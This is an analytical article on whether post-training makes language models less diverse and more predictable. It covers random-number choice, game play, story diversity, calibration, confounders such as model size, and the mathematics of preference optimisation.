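This doesn't rule out a real gap between base and aligned models. Post-training separates the two groups, and West and Potts set out to study its effect. But a line through two groups mainly compares their averages, so it can't show that each extra benchmark point reduces unpredictability.

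West and Potts's ten models also provide less evidence than their number suggests, because six of them are stages of a single recipe and so are far from independent. With ten independent models, a correlation has to be beyond about ±0.63 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and with only four, it has to be beyond ±0.95. Playing 500 games with each model makes its score more precise but doesn't make the models more independent.

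### Size as a confounder

Model size is an obvious confounder here, meaning that it affects both benchmark scores and unpredictable play and so distorts the correlation between them. In tests by Meta, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model scored 66.7 on MMLU and 37.1 on MMLU-Pro, while the 70-billion-parameter one scored 79.3 and 53.8. The larger base model also did better in both games, as did the larger Tulu models. Comparing only the base models would therefore suggest that models with higher benchmark scores play more unpredictably.

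Larger size therefore tends to push the overall correlation up, while post-training pushes it down. A partial correlation removes the part that a third variable can explain. For benchmark score *x*, game score *y* and size *z*, it is

$$r_{xy\cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}$$

For hide-and-seek, the correlations across the eight aligned models are 0.06 between benchmark average and game score, 0.96 between benchmark average and size, and 0.27 between game score and size. With unrounded values, the formula gives a correlation of −0.77 between benchmark average and game score after controlling for size. Among aligned models of the same size, those with higher benchmark averages were clearly worse at hiding, and the differences in size had concealed this. For rock-paper-scissors, controlling for size changes the correlation from −0.12 to −0.35.

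The adjusted correlations support West and Potts better than the raw ones do, but they depend strongly on which models are included. Leaving out the two Tulu-SFT models weakens the hide-and-seek correlation from −0.77 to −0.57. Among the three larger models that had gone through preference optimisation, the correlation is positive, at 0.89, because Llama-Instruct had both the lowest benchmark average and the worst hide-and-seek score. Three models are too few to show much, however.

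Which variables to control for also depends on the question. A study of what post-training does should control for model size, but controlling for whether a model has been post-trained would remove the effect that West and Potts wanted to measure.

### Changes within matched pairs

Matched pairs remove differences in pretraining without relying on a statistical adjustment. Let *B* be a model's benchmark score and *U* its score on an unpredictability task. As a simple approximation, suppose each score is the sum of a contribution from base model *i* and one from post-training recipe *j*:

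$$B_{ij} = a_i + b_j, \qquad U_{ij} = c_i + d_j$$

A correlation across all models mixes the effects of pretraining and post-training. If pretraining on better data raises both *a* and *c*, the correlation can be positive even when every post-training recipe raises *B* and lowers *U*. Subtracting the base model's scores from the aligned model's removes *a* and *c*, leaving only the changes due to post-training. Treating the two effects as additive is an approximation, because a recipe's effect can depend on the base model, but the difference between a base model and its aligned version still gives the effect of one recipe on that base model.

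Comparing consecutive stages of the same recipe works in a similar way. The table combines Ai2's averages with West and Potts's game scores.

| Stage added | Size | Benchmark average | Hide-and-seek | Rock-paper-scissors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 8 billion | +4.0 | −31.8 | −9.5 |
| DPO | 70 billion | +3.3 | −36.4 | −12.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | 8 billion | +0.4 | −5.2 | −5.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 70 billion | +0.1 | −3.4 | +0.4 |

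DPO raised the benchmark average much more than reinforcement learning did, and it also did more damage in both games. This is better evidence of a common cause than the overall correlation, because each row compares a model with its immediate predecessor. But it doesn't show that the benchmark gain and the losses in the games came from the same change inside the model. A training stage can have several effects, and a developer might be able to keep one and avoid another.

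The average also depends on which tests it includes. One of Ai2's tests, AlpacaEval 2, measures how often a judge model prefers a model's answers to those of a reference model. It accounts for 44% of the total gain from DPO at 8 billion parameters and 58% at 70 billion. DPO trains a model to write preferred answers, so much of its benchmark gain came on a test of nearly the same thing. The MMLU score rose by 2.8 points at the smaller size and 4.4 at the larger.

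### How the choice of models can create a trade-off

The correlation between two benchmarks can change sign depending on which models researchers include. In *BenchScope*, the correlation between MATH and MuSR was −0.64 among 188 selected models, so those that were better at mathematics tended to be worse at reasoning about stories. Across all 4,576 models, it was about +0.50.

*BenchScope* attributes the result to model size in its introduction, but the partial correlations don't fit this explanation. It calls the result a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship that holds within separate groups reverses when the groups are combined. That would make sense if mathematics and story reasoning conflicted among models of equal size, while larger models were better at both.

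| Models | Before controlling for size | After controlling for size |
|---|---|---|
| Selected set of 188 | −0.635 | −0.625 |
| Full leaderboard | about +0.5 | +0.32 |

Controlling for size hardly changes the correlation in the selected set, and the correlation across the full leaderboard stays positive (based on the 3,502 models whose size is known). The two correlations still have opposite signs, so something other than size must explain the difference. Sha and Zhao suggest selection or differences in training style. The selected set consists of models with public results for every subtask, and it contains too many well-known models to represent the whole leaderboard.

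Selection can create a negative correlation between unrelated abilities. Suppose that, of 100 models, 25 are good at both mathematics and stories, 25 only at mathematics, 25 only at stories, and 25 at neither. The correlation between the two abilities is zero. If people publish detailed results only for models that are good at one or both, the correlation among the remaining 75 is −0.5, because every model in that group that is bad at mathematics must be good at stories.

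Sha and Zhao don't show that this process explains their result, but it could also affect studies of the alignment tax. A model that neither follows instructions nor writes varied text has little chance of becoming popular. Researchers who choose popular models may therefore find a trade-off between the two qualities even if no training method causes one. West and Potts's matched comparisons are less vulnerable to this problem than their overall pattern, because each comparison measures how a particular base model changed. But because they chose popular recipes, the size of the loss could still be unrepresentative.

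A partial correlation can correct for biased selection only if researchers can measure what caused the bias. In Sha and Zhao's smaller set, controlling for model size strengthened the correlation between IFEval and MuSR from −0.31 to −0.61 but weakened the one between BBH and MATH from −0.21 to −0.02. Neither adjusted figure necessarily applies to models outside the set.

### The sign depends on the task

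The other choice is which tasks to use as measures of unpredictability or originality. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues, 2026) collected results for aligned models on seven benchmarks of creativity and diversity. The table shows each one's correlation with MMLU-Pro. The number of models varies because few had scores on every benchmark.

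| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Hivemind | Different answers to the same open-ended question | −0.59 |
| NoveltyBench | Answers that are both different and good | −0.32 |
| LiveIdeaBench | Research ideas that judge models rate highly | +0.18 |
| Mazur Creative Writing | Stories that use all the required elements well | +0.47 |
| Kombine | Original and useful combinations of unrelated things | +0.61 |
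| EQ-Bench Creative Writing | Writing that a judge model prefers | +0.77 |
| Arena Creative Writing | Writing that users vote for | +0.87 |

A researcher who measured creativity with Hivemind could report that stronger models are less creative, and one who used Arena could report the opposite. Each would be correct about the benchmark they used. Hivemind compares a model's answers with each other, while Arena users choose which of two models' answers they prefer. A model that writes nearly the same excellent story every time can do well on Arena and badly on Hivemind.

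NoveltyBench is the closest of the seven to West and Potts's tasks, since its prompts include rolling an imaginary 20-sided die. But its negative correlation is weak and depends heavily on one small model, Google's Gemma 2 2B, which had one of the lowest MMLU-Pro scores, 16%, and the highest NoveltyBench score. Removing that model and recalculating from the scores Schapiro and colleagues list changes the correlation from −0.32 to about −0.13.

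The Hivemind result is stronger but comes from only 21 models. Even if the models were independent, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.8 to −0.2. But many share a developer, and developers differ a great deal in how diverse their models' output is. Claude 3 Haiku scored 42% on MMLU-Pro and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 44%, but their Hivemind diversity scores were 0.13 and 0.19, a large difference given that all 21 models scored between 0.11 and 0.20.

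The Llama models also show why the correlation doesn't amount to a fixed price for each benchmark point.

| Aligned Llama model | MMLU-Pro | Hivemind diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 22% | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 0.19 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 63% | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66% | 0.13 |

From the first model to the third, which is more than twenty times as large, MMLU-Pro rose by 41 points and diversity fell by only 0.02. From the third to the fourth, MMLU-Pro rose by 3 points, but diversity fell by 0.05. Whatever Meta changed between Llama 3.1 and 3.3 had a larger effect on diversity than the difference in size did. The NoveltyBench score also fell between those two versions, from 3.72 to 2.87.

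All the models in these correlations had been through post-training, so the results show how aligned models differ from each other, not what alignment does to a base model. A strong model may be more repetitive because of its size, its developer's choice of training data, or the amount of post-training it received. Schapiro and colleagues also compared five matched pairs on a word-association test. There too, the direction of the change depended on whether they scored single answers or counted the different words a model used over many attempts.

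Even "diversity" can refer to measures that give different results. *CreativityPrism* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on eight creative tasks and sorted the results into quality, novelty and diversity. Models that did well on quality also tended to do well on diversity, but novelty often correlated weakly or negatively with the other measures. Some of the diversity measures assess variety within one answer, such as how unrelated the words in a list are. A model can score well on these even if it produces the same varied list every time.

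Adding a test of unpredictability to an existing leaderboard would not solve the problem of choosing between these measures. Sha and Zhao prove that if two standardised scores have a correlation of ρ, any weighted sum with positive weights must have a correlation with at least one of them no higher than

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{2}}$$

MMLU-Pro and Hivemind have a correlation of −0.59, so no combined score can have a correlation above 0.45 with both. A combined score would be a poor guide to at least one of them, so a leaderboard would have to report them separately.

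### Why a missing combination does not prove a limit

If benchmark performance and unpredictability conflict, no model should score high on both. Even if no current model does, that is weak evidence of a conflict. Developers have had many reasons to improve benchmark scores and hardly any to improve play in hide-and-seek, so it may be that nobody has tried to build a model that does well at both.

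The finished 70-billion-parameter Tulu model beat its 8-billion-parameter counterpart on Ai2's tests and in both games, so any limit on doing well at both would have to apply to models of a given size or computing budget. Even at a fixed size, a higher benchmark average doesn't always come with worse play. The smaller Llama-Instruct averaged 62.2 on Ai2's tests, against 60.4 for the smaller Tulu-SFT, and was better at hide-and-seek, though much worse at rock-paper-scissors. Neither came close to the base model's result in hide-and-seek, so although the comparison shows that training recipes differ in their effects, it doesn't show that a developer can avoid the loss.

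A direct test would reward a model during post-training for both unpredictable play and correct answers, and vary the weight of each reward. If benchmark scores fell every time the model became harder to predict, across several methods and base models, that would be much better evidence of a limit than results from more existing models. If scores and unpredictability improved together, there would be no limit at the levels the model reached.

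## Whether the loss appears across model families

West and Potts tested only models built on Llama 3.1, so a quirk of that family could explain their results. If post-training in general makes models more predictable, matched pairs from other developers should show the same change. Two studies from the second half of 2026 tested random choice in models from six developers, and in every pair they could compare, the aligned model did worse overall. Other studies of stories, factual answers and word associations had less consistent results. Most of this work measured only what the models lost, but showing a trade-off also requires finding a gain in benchmark scores in the same models.

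### Calculating the probability of every number

Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, asked models for a random whole number from 1 to *N*, with *N* set to 5, 10, 20, 30 or 100. West and Potts had counted 1,500 answers per model. Ansari instead read the probability of each number directly from the model, which removes the chance variation of sampling.

A number may take more than one token to write, so the calculation multiplies the probabilities of its tokens, then multiplies the result by the probability that the model stops there:

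$$P(n) = \sum_{v} \Big[ \prod_i P(v_i \mid \text{prompt}, v_{<i}) \Big] \times P(\text{stop} \mid \text{prompt}, v)$$

Here *v* is a way of writing the number *n*, with or without a space in front. The stopping term distinguishes numbers that start with the same digits, such as 1 and 17. Suppose a model writes digit by digit and starts with "1" 30% of the time. It then stops in 20% of those cases and adds "7" in 50% of them. The answer 1 has a probability of 0.06, and 17 has a probability of 0.15 if the model always stops after the 7. Without the stopping term, 1 would get a probability of 0.30, most of which belongs to longer numbers.

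Ansari rescaled the valid numbers' probabilities to add up to one and measured their total variation distance from an even spread. As a check, Ansari sampled 5,000 answers from one small Qwen model. The model's most common number made up 58.7% of the valid answers, close to the calculated 57.9%.

The base and aligned models received different prompts. The aligned models got the request as a user's message, and the reply already began with "Answer: " so that a number had to come next. The base models got two worked examples, with the answers 4 and 9, before the request. Seeing two different answers might make a base model's own answers more varied, which would exaggerate the gap. Starting the reply with "Answer: " probably matters less, since Google's aligned gemma-3-4b was 0.966 away from an even distribution with it and 0.963 without it.

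Post-training made the outputs less even in all 15 usable pairs. The table shows eight of these pairs for the range 1 to 30, where the largest possible distance is 0.967.

| Model | Distance, base | Distance, aligned | Favourite, base | Favourite, aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-4b | 0.135 | 0.966 | 5 | 17 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.196 | 0.946 | 15 | 17 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.445 | 0.960 | 17 | 15 |
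| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.110 | 0.784 | 22 | 17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.107 | 0.623 | 25 | 14 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.063 | 0.520 | 19 | 17 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.498 | 0.739 | 17 | 14 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.145 | 0.260 | 17 | 17 |

The aligned gemma-3-4b would almost always name the number 17, which it gave a probability above 0.999. At the other extreme, Hugging Face's SmolLM2 changed little after post-training, and its aligned version spread probability more evenly than the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B. Differences between families can therefore be larger than the effect of post-training.

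The fifteen-out-of-fifteen result is somewhat weaker evidence than it sounds, because eight of the pairs are Alibaba's Qwen models and three are Meta's. None of the models has more than 8 billion parameters, and Ansari switched off the reasoning that Qwen3 models normally write before answering. Two more pairs dropped out because at least one model in each rarely answered with a bare number. One of those pairs, gemma-2-2b, moved in the same direction, from 0.106 to 0.542.

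The sampling software did not cause the loss either. Many services discard the least likely tokens before sampling, but a common version of this setting typically changed a model's distribution by only 0.035.

### No shared favourite above 10

Aligned models mostly agree on a favourite number when the range is short. Ansari had 33 sets of results for aligned models, with most models appearing twice because they answered in two prompt formats. The favourite was 3 in 30 of the 33 sets for the range 1 to 5, and 7 in 28 sets for 1 to 10. The models agreed less on longer ranges, where the most common favourites were 14 for 1 to 20 (12 sets), 17 for 1 to 30 (14 sets) and 42 for 1 to 100 (13 sets).

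The base model's most likely number did not predict the aligned model's. The base version of Qwen3-1.7B was most likely to answer 17, but the aligned version answered 15 with a probability of 0.993 and almost never answered 17. The probability of 17 rose in ten of the 15 pairs and fell in the other five. Post-training therefore concentrates each model's answers on a few numbers that differ between models, so an opponent would have to learn them for each model.

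The aligned models did tend to avoid the same numbers. Base models named the lowest and highest numbers in a range 30 to 60% as often as a typical number in between, while aligned models almost never named them. In the range 1 to 100, base models chose multiples of ten nearly as often as they would if every number were equally likely, while aligned models hardly ever did. People asked for a random number also seem to avoid the ends of a range, perhaps because those numbers don't look random. Aligned models may have picked up such habits from their training data, but Ansari could not test this without access to it.

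### Following stated probabilities

Random choices don't have to be evenly spread. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) stated a distribution in the prompt and asked for a single draw from it, repeating this 200 times for each of five distributions. They compared base and aligned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Qwen2.5-7B at temperature 1. The base models saw three worked examples first.

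The average distance from the stated distribution rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen. The table below includes the score of a hypothetical model that always gives the most likely option.

| Stated distribution | Always the same answer | Llama, base | Llama, aligned | Mistral, base | Mistral, aligned | Qwen, aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
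| Even choice from 1 to 5 | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Fair coin | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| Coin with a 70/30 split | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Five options, 40% at each end | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Five options, 50% on one | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Average | 0.54 | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.54 |

The aligned Qwen matches the imaginary model in every row, giving practically the same answer every time. The aligned Llama could still describe all five distributions fairly accurately when asked for a list of 20 draws. Mistral's developer says it used SFT without RLHF in post-training, so RLHF cannot be necessary for the loss. The base models were far from perfect too, and all three did badly on the two uneven distributions with five options.

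Post-training doesn't make every random choice worse in every model. On the 70/30 coin, Llama's distance fell from 0.15 to 0.02, so the aligned model followed the instruction almost exactly. But the same model named one side of the fair coin about 91% of the time. Jang and colleagues don't explain the improvement, and a model that leans towards one option can match a skewed distribution by luck.

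### Training stages and the size of the change

Jang and colleagues also tested each stage of OLMo 2, an Ai2 model built on a different base from the Tulu models in West and Potts's study. The average distance was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after SFT, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after reinforcement learning. SFT and DPO increased the distance by about the same amount, and reinforcement learning increased it much less, roughly as in the two games West and Potts used. Each stage started from the previous one, so the figures don't show what DPO alone would have done to the base model.

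The loss seems to come from training a model to follow instructions, not from further training in general. Alibaba made Qwen2.5-Coder by training the Qwen2.5 base model on trillions more tokens, without instructions and answers. The resulting model's average distance was 0.168, slightly better than the base model's 0.203.

The researchers then varied the amount of post-training artificially. They subtracted the base model's parameters from the aligned model's and added back a multiple α of the difference:

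$$\theta(\alpha) = \theta_{\text{base}} + \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{aligned}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

The model is the base model at α = 0 and the aligned model at α = 1. At α = 1.25, it goes a quarter further in the same direction. For OLMo 2, the aligned model is the one after supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

| α | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, base to SFT | 0.236 | 0.234 | 0.254 | 0.274 | 0.317 | 0.410 |
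| Qwen2.5, base to aligned | 0.198 | 0.248 | 0.291 | 0.379 | 0.459 | 0.519 |

Every version in this experiment received the same prompt, with three worked examples, so only the parameters differed. This also addresses the main weakness of comparing matched pairs. Qwen's distance still rose by 0.26, compared with 0.34 when each model got its own format, so the prompt format explains perhaps a quarter of Qwen's loss in the original comparison. The format made almost no difference for OLMo 2 after SFT.

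For OLMo 2, half of the parameter change produced less than a quarter of the loss. If the model already had most of the benchmark gain at that point, a developer could keep much of the benefit with little of the loss. Jang and colleagues did not measure benchmark scores, so their experiment does not show whether it did.

### Accuracy in the same three pairs

Ansari did not measure benchmark scores either. But Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, tested the same three pairs as Jang and colleagues on multiple-choice questions from ARC-Easy (school science), MMLU and CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge). Combining the two studies gives a rough test of whether the models that lost the most also gained the most on benchmarks.

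| Matched pair | Rise in distance from stated probabilities | ARC-Easy | MMLU | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.15 | 0.0 | +4.3 | +5.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.26 | +3.3 | +0.1 | +11.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.34 | +1.0 | −0.1 | −2.7 |

Llama and Mistral are consistent with a common cause, since post-training raised their average accuracy and made their random choices worse. Qwen had the largest loss but no gain in average accuracy. It may have become much better at following instructions, which is where the Yi models made most of their leaderboard gains from post-training, but neither study tested Qwen for this.

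Post-training also made all three models more confident on all three tests. Qwen's accuracy on MMLU stayed at about 72%, while the entropy of its answer probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.430 to 0.131. Its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, rose from 4.4 to 21.3 percentage points. Calibration error rose in all nine combinations of model and test. The accuracy scores didn't reflect these changes, just as GPT-4's exam scores didn't reflect its loss of calibration.

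Proskurina and colleagues also had each model write five explanations for its answer to each question. After post-training, explanations for the same question shared more wording in all nine combinations, but the variety of word pairs rose in some and fell in others. Part of the increase in shared wording came from differences in length and in the chosen answer. On CommonsenseQA, the measured variety between Qwen's explanations fell by 0.080 overall, but by only 0.036 on questions where both versions chose the same answer and the researchers had matched the lengths.

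### Stories and model size

Stories give a model far more options than a coin or a list of numbers. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) had models write many stories that began with "Once upon a time". Another language model then labelled each story's main character, location, genre and five other features. The researchers calculated the entropy of the labels for each feature, which is high when the stories differ, and averaged the eight results.

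In matched pairs of base and aligned models from Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 72 billion parameters) and Llama 3 (1 to 70 billion), the aligned models wrote less varied stories in both families. The gap widened with size, because larger base models wrote more varied stories and larger aligned models wrote less varied ones. Asking an aligned model to brainstorm first, or to write several different stories in one reply, raised its diversity but did not close the gap.

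Size doesn't have this effect on every task. West and Potts found that the larger Llama 3.1 base model chose single numbers less evenly than the smaller one. In Ansari's results for the range 1 to 30, the aligned Qwen2.5 models' distance from an even distribution rose from 0.626 to 0.739 and 0.910, then fell to 0.784, as their size increased from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

Springer and colleagues suggest that larger models lose more story diversity because they more closely fit the SFT data, which covers a narrower range of stories than the pretraining text. In their experiments, models that fitted the SFT data better wrote less varied stories, and training on more SFT examples reduced diversity further.

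The researchers reported benchmark scores for smaller models that they trained themselves, but not for the Qwen and Llama pairs. With the smaller models, they compared ordinary SFT with a method that separates what a story is about from how the model writes it. During pretraining, they placed short labels, such as a topic or a location, before each passage. During SFT, the model learned to write answers that matched given labels but, with rare exceptions, did not learn which labels to choose. The finished model writes labels first and then an answer that fits them, so its choice of subject still reflects the pretraining text.

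| Measure | 0.6 billion | 1 billion | 2.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story diversity, ordinary base model | 8.24 | 8.47 | 8.56 |
| Story diversity, ordinary SFT | 6.86 | 6.64 | 6.88 |
| Story diversity, SFT with labels | 7.87 | 7.67 | 8.30 |
| Average accuracy, ordinary SFT | 53.1% | 57.7% | 62.4% |
| Average accuracy, SFT with labels | 54.5% | 56.6% | 62.3% |

At the largest size, the method removed about 85% of the gap in story diversity and left average accuracy on nine tests almost unchanged. Two aligned models can therefore have nearly the same benchmark average but very different story diversity, which is evidence against a strict trade-off between the two, at least for small models after SFT. The experiments did not include preference optimisation. The method also largely depends on labelling the pretraining text, so a developer could not simply apply it to an existing base model.

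### Repeated answers to factual questions

The results vary much more for factual questions. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) collected ten answers to each of 200 TruthfulQA questions and grouped answers that shared enough wording. If all ten fall into one group, comparing them gives no warning that the answer may be wrong. Liu calls this cost the "alignment tax".

| Model | Stage | Questions with one group | Average number of groups |
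|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Base | 1.0% | 9.26 |
| Qwen3-14B | Aligned | 28.5% | 3.58 |
| Zephyr (from Mistral 7B) | Base | 0.0% | 9.28 |
| Zephyr (from Mistral 7B) | SFT | 1.5% | 8.63 |
| Zephyr (from Mistral 7B) | DPO | 4.0% | 8.01 |
| Tulu 3 (from Llama 3.1 8B) | Base | 0.0% | 9.46 |
| Tulu 3 (from Llama 3.1 8B) | SFT | 0.0% | 9.02 |
| Tulu 3 (from Llama 3.1 8B) | DPO and reinforcement learning | 0.5% | 9.31 |

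A model can apparently phrase its answers in many ways and still be easy to beat at hide-and-seek. West and Potts tested the same Tulu recipe at the same size, and in their games the finished model was far more predictable than its base model. On TruthfulQA, its answers were almost as varied as the base model's, and the difference was not statistically significant.

Part of the contrast may come from Liu's measure of variety, which puts answers with the same meaning but different wording into separate groups. When Liu grouped answers by meaning instead, the share of questions for which the aligned Qwen model's answers all fell into one group rose from 40% to 79% on the full set of 790 questions. In a test on 50 questions, raising the limit on Qwen's answers from 40 to 200 tokens also changed the share, reducing it from 32% to 8%.

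Liu also reports low rates of repetition for aligned Llama 3.2 and Mistral models, but compares them with Qwen's base model, so those figures don't measure what post-training changed. Liu did not compare the base and aligned models' benchmark scores.

*From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026) compared four matched pairs of models on a related measure, a score for divergence in writing style, and concluded that alignment training does not make the divergence worse. The score rose in three pairs, about thirteenfold for OLMo-1B (from 8.08 to 104.60), but none of the changes was statistically significant. With only four pairs and such a noisy measure, this is weak evidence that nothing changed.

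### Variety of ideas among simulated people

A researcher who uses a model in place of survey respondents needs it to imitate people who think differently from each other. In *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, the study that the Kempner Institute summarised, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024) tested whether models can do this. They simulated 150 people per model, for example by varying the age, job and home town in the prompt, and asked each simulated person twice which colour went best with each of 199 words.

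If everyone in a group has the same associations, two answers from one person differ about as much as answers from two people. The researchers scored each group by subtracting the first difference from the second and dividing by √2. If one person's answers were typically 10 units apart and different people's were 30 apart, the score would be about 14. Real people scored 15.82, and every model scored far lower. Models trained on preferences scored 0.495 lower on average than their comparison models. They also showed less variety when judging which animals or politicians were most alike. Google's Gemma models were a partial exception, because preference training did not reduce the variety of their colour answers when the researchers varied the temperature.

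The study provides little evidence about base models, though. Llama 2 was the only base model among the ten, and Murthy and colleagues left it out of the results because too many of its answers were invalid. The other comparison models had already learned to follow instructions, so the results concern the effect of adding preference training to instruction tuning. Some pairs were also not consecutive training stages. Mistral-Instruct and Zephyr, for example, share a base model, but different developers fine-tuned them, so their SFT data may explain part of the difference. The researchers did not measure benchmark scores.

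Karouzos and colleagues came closest to measuring both sides of a trade-off in other model families. In their Olmo 3 study, they recorded accuracy and diversity for the same models on the same tasks, but they did not test random choice.

### Closed models

The companies behind the leading closed models of late 2026 have not released the base versions, so outsiders can measure how predictable a finished model is but not how much of its predictability came from post-training. Jang and colleagues tested several closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all older than the current leaders. The last column averages the same five distributions as before.

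| Closed model | Favourite number from 1 to 100 | Share of answers | Average distance from stated probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42 | 78% | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.4 | 73 | 11% | 0.29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47 | 100% | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42 | 91% | 0.35 |

When asked for a random number, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 47 in all 200 attempts. GPT-5.4 was much less predictable and gave 59 different numbers, though 200 truly random draws would contain about 87. It also followed the stated probabilities better than the aligned 8-billion-parameter Llama, so a newer and more capable model isn't always worse at random choice. OpenAI may have trained GPT-5.4 in a way that preserved more variety, or its base model may have spread its answers unusually evenly to begin with. Outsiders can't tell which without access to the base model.

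Closed services also limit what researchers can measure. Jang and colleagues could read the probabilities of GPT-4o's 20 most likely tokens, but Ansari's method needs the probability of every number in the range. For models that hide their probabilities, researchers have to collect repeated answers, as Foster did with models from late 2026.

The nearest substitutes are large open models. Jang and colleagues note that their own evidence lacks a matched comparison at 70 billion parameters or more. West and Potts's games supply part of that comparison for Llama 3.1, and the stories that Springer and colleagues collected include some from a Qwen2.5 pair with 72 billion parameters. Neither family received the post-training that closed developers use now, so the size of the loss in today's leading models remains unknown. Those developers could measure it, since they have their models from both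 before and after post-training. OpenAI published such a comparison of exam scores and calibration for GPT-4, and adding a few hundred requests for a random number would take very little compute.

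## Whether preference optimisation must narrow a model's outputs

Post-training made models worse overall at choosing randomly in every matched pair that researchers could compare, but developers might have been able to avoid this. RLHF and DPO, which are both forms of preference optimisation, push a model towards a specific probability distribution. A short calculation shows when that distribution will be narrower than the one the model started with, which partly answers the question for these methods.

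### The optimum of reward minus a penalty

RLHF raises the average score *r*(*y*) that the reward model gives to an answer *y*, with a penalty for leaving a reference model, usually the model as it stood after SFT. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models give every answer the same probability and grows as they move apart. If π is the model in training, π<sub>ref</sub> the reference model and β the weight of the penalty, the quantity to maximise is

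$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

To find the best π, multiply each reference probability by exp(*r*/β) and divide by the total, *Z*, so that the results add up to one:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives *r*(*y*) = β log π\*(*y*) − β log π<sub>ref</sub>(*y*) + β log *Z*. Substituting this into the first formula cancels the reference terms:

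$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}$$

The first term is the same for every π. The sum is the KL divergence between π and π\*, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are identical, so the best possible model is π\*. DPO has the same optimum. The rearranged formula expresses the reward in terms of the two models' probabilities, and *Z* cancels in a comparison of two answers to the same prompt. DPO can therefore fit the language model to raters' choices without a separate reward model.

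*Z* also cancels from the ratio between two answers' probabilities:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} \exp\!\left(\frac{r(y_1) - r(y_2)}{\beta}\right)$$

If the rewards are equal, the last factor is 1, and the two answers keep the proportions they had in the reference model for any β. For example, a base model asked for a whole number from 0 to 10 might give 7 a probability of 0.12 and each of the other ten numbers 0.088. If all eleven earn the same reward, the optimum has the same probabilities. Training could then remove invalid replies without making the choice of number less even. The optimum can be narrower than the base model only if the reward favours some valid answers over others or SFT has already narrowed the reference model.

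If several answers share the highest reward and there is no penalty, putting all the probability on one of them is as good as spreading it, as Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Diverse Preference Optimization*. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) had made the stronger argument, in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, that maximising reward alone unavoidably ends in a degenerate distribution. Ai2 left the penalty out of Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, yet Karouzos and colleagues found that average diversity changed little at that stage, so limited training without a penalty need not end in collapse.

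*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) presents the penalty as protection against collapse, because the optimum gives some probability to every answer that the reference model allows. This protection is weak, since a model can answer 7 with probability 0.999 and still give every other number some chance.

### How small preferences turn into near-certain answers

Reward models usually learn from comparisons under the Bradley–Terry model. If a share *p* of raters prefers answer A to answer B, the difference in reward is log(*p*/(1−*p*)). Substituting this into the ratio above raises the raters' odds, *p*/(1−*p*), to the power 1/β. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, report that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, so the power is between 10 and 100. The table shows the result for two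 answers that are equally likely under the reference model.

| Raters who prefer A | Probability of A, β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | over 99.9% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 80% | 80% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The model matches the raters only at β = 1. Suppose raters prefer 7 to any other number in 55% of comparisons, perhaps because it looks more random. If the reference model chose all eleven numbers equally often, the optimised model would choose 7 in 43% of cases at β = 0.1.

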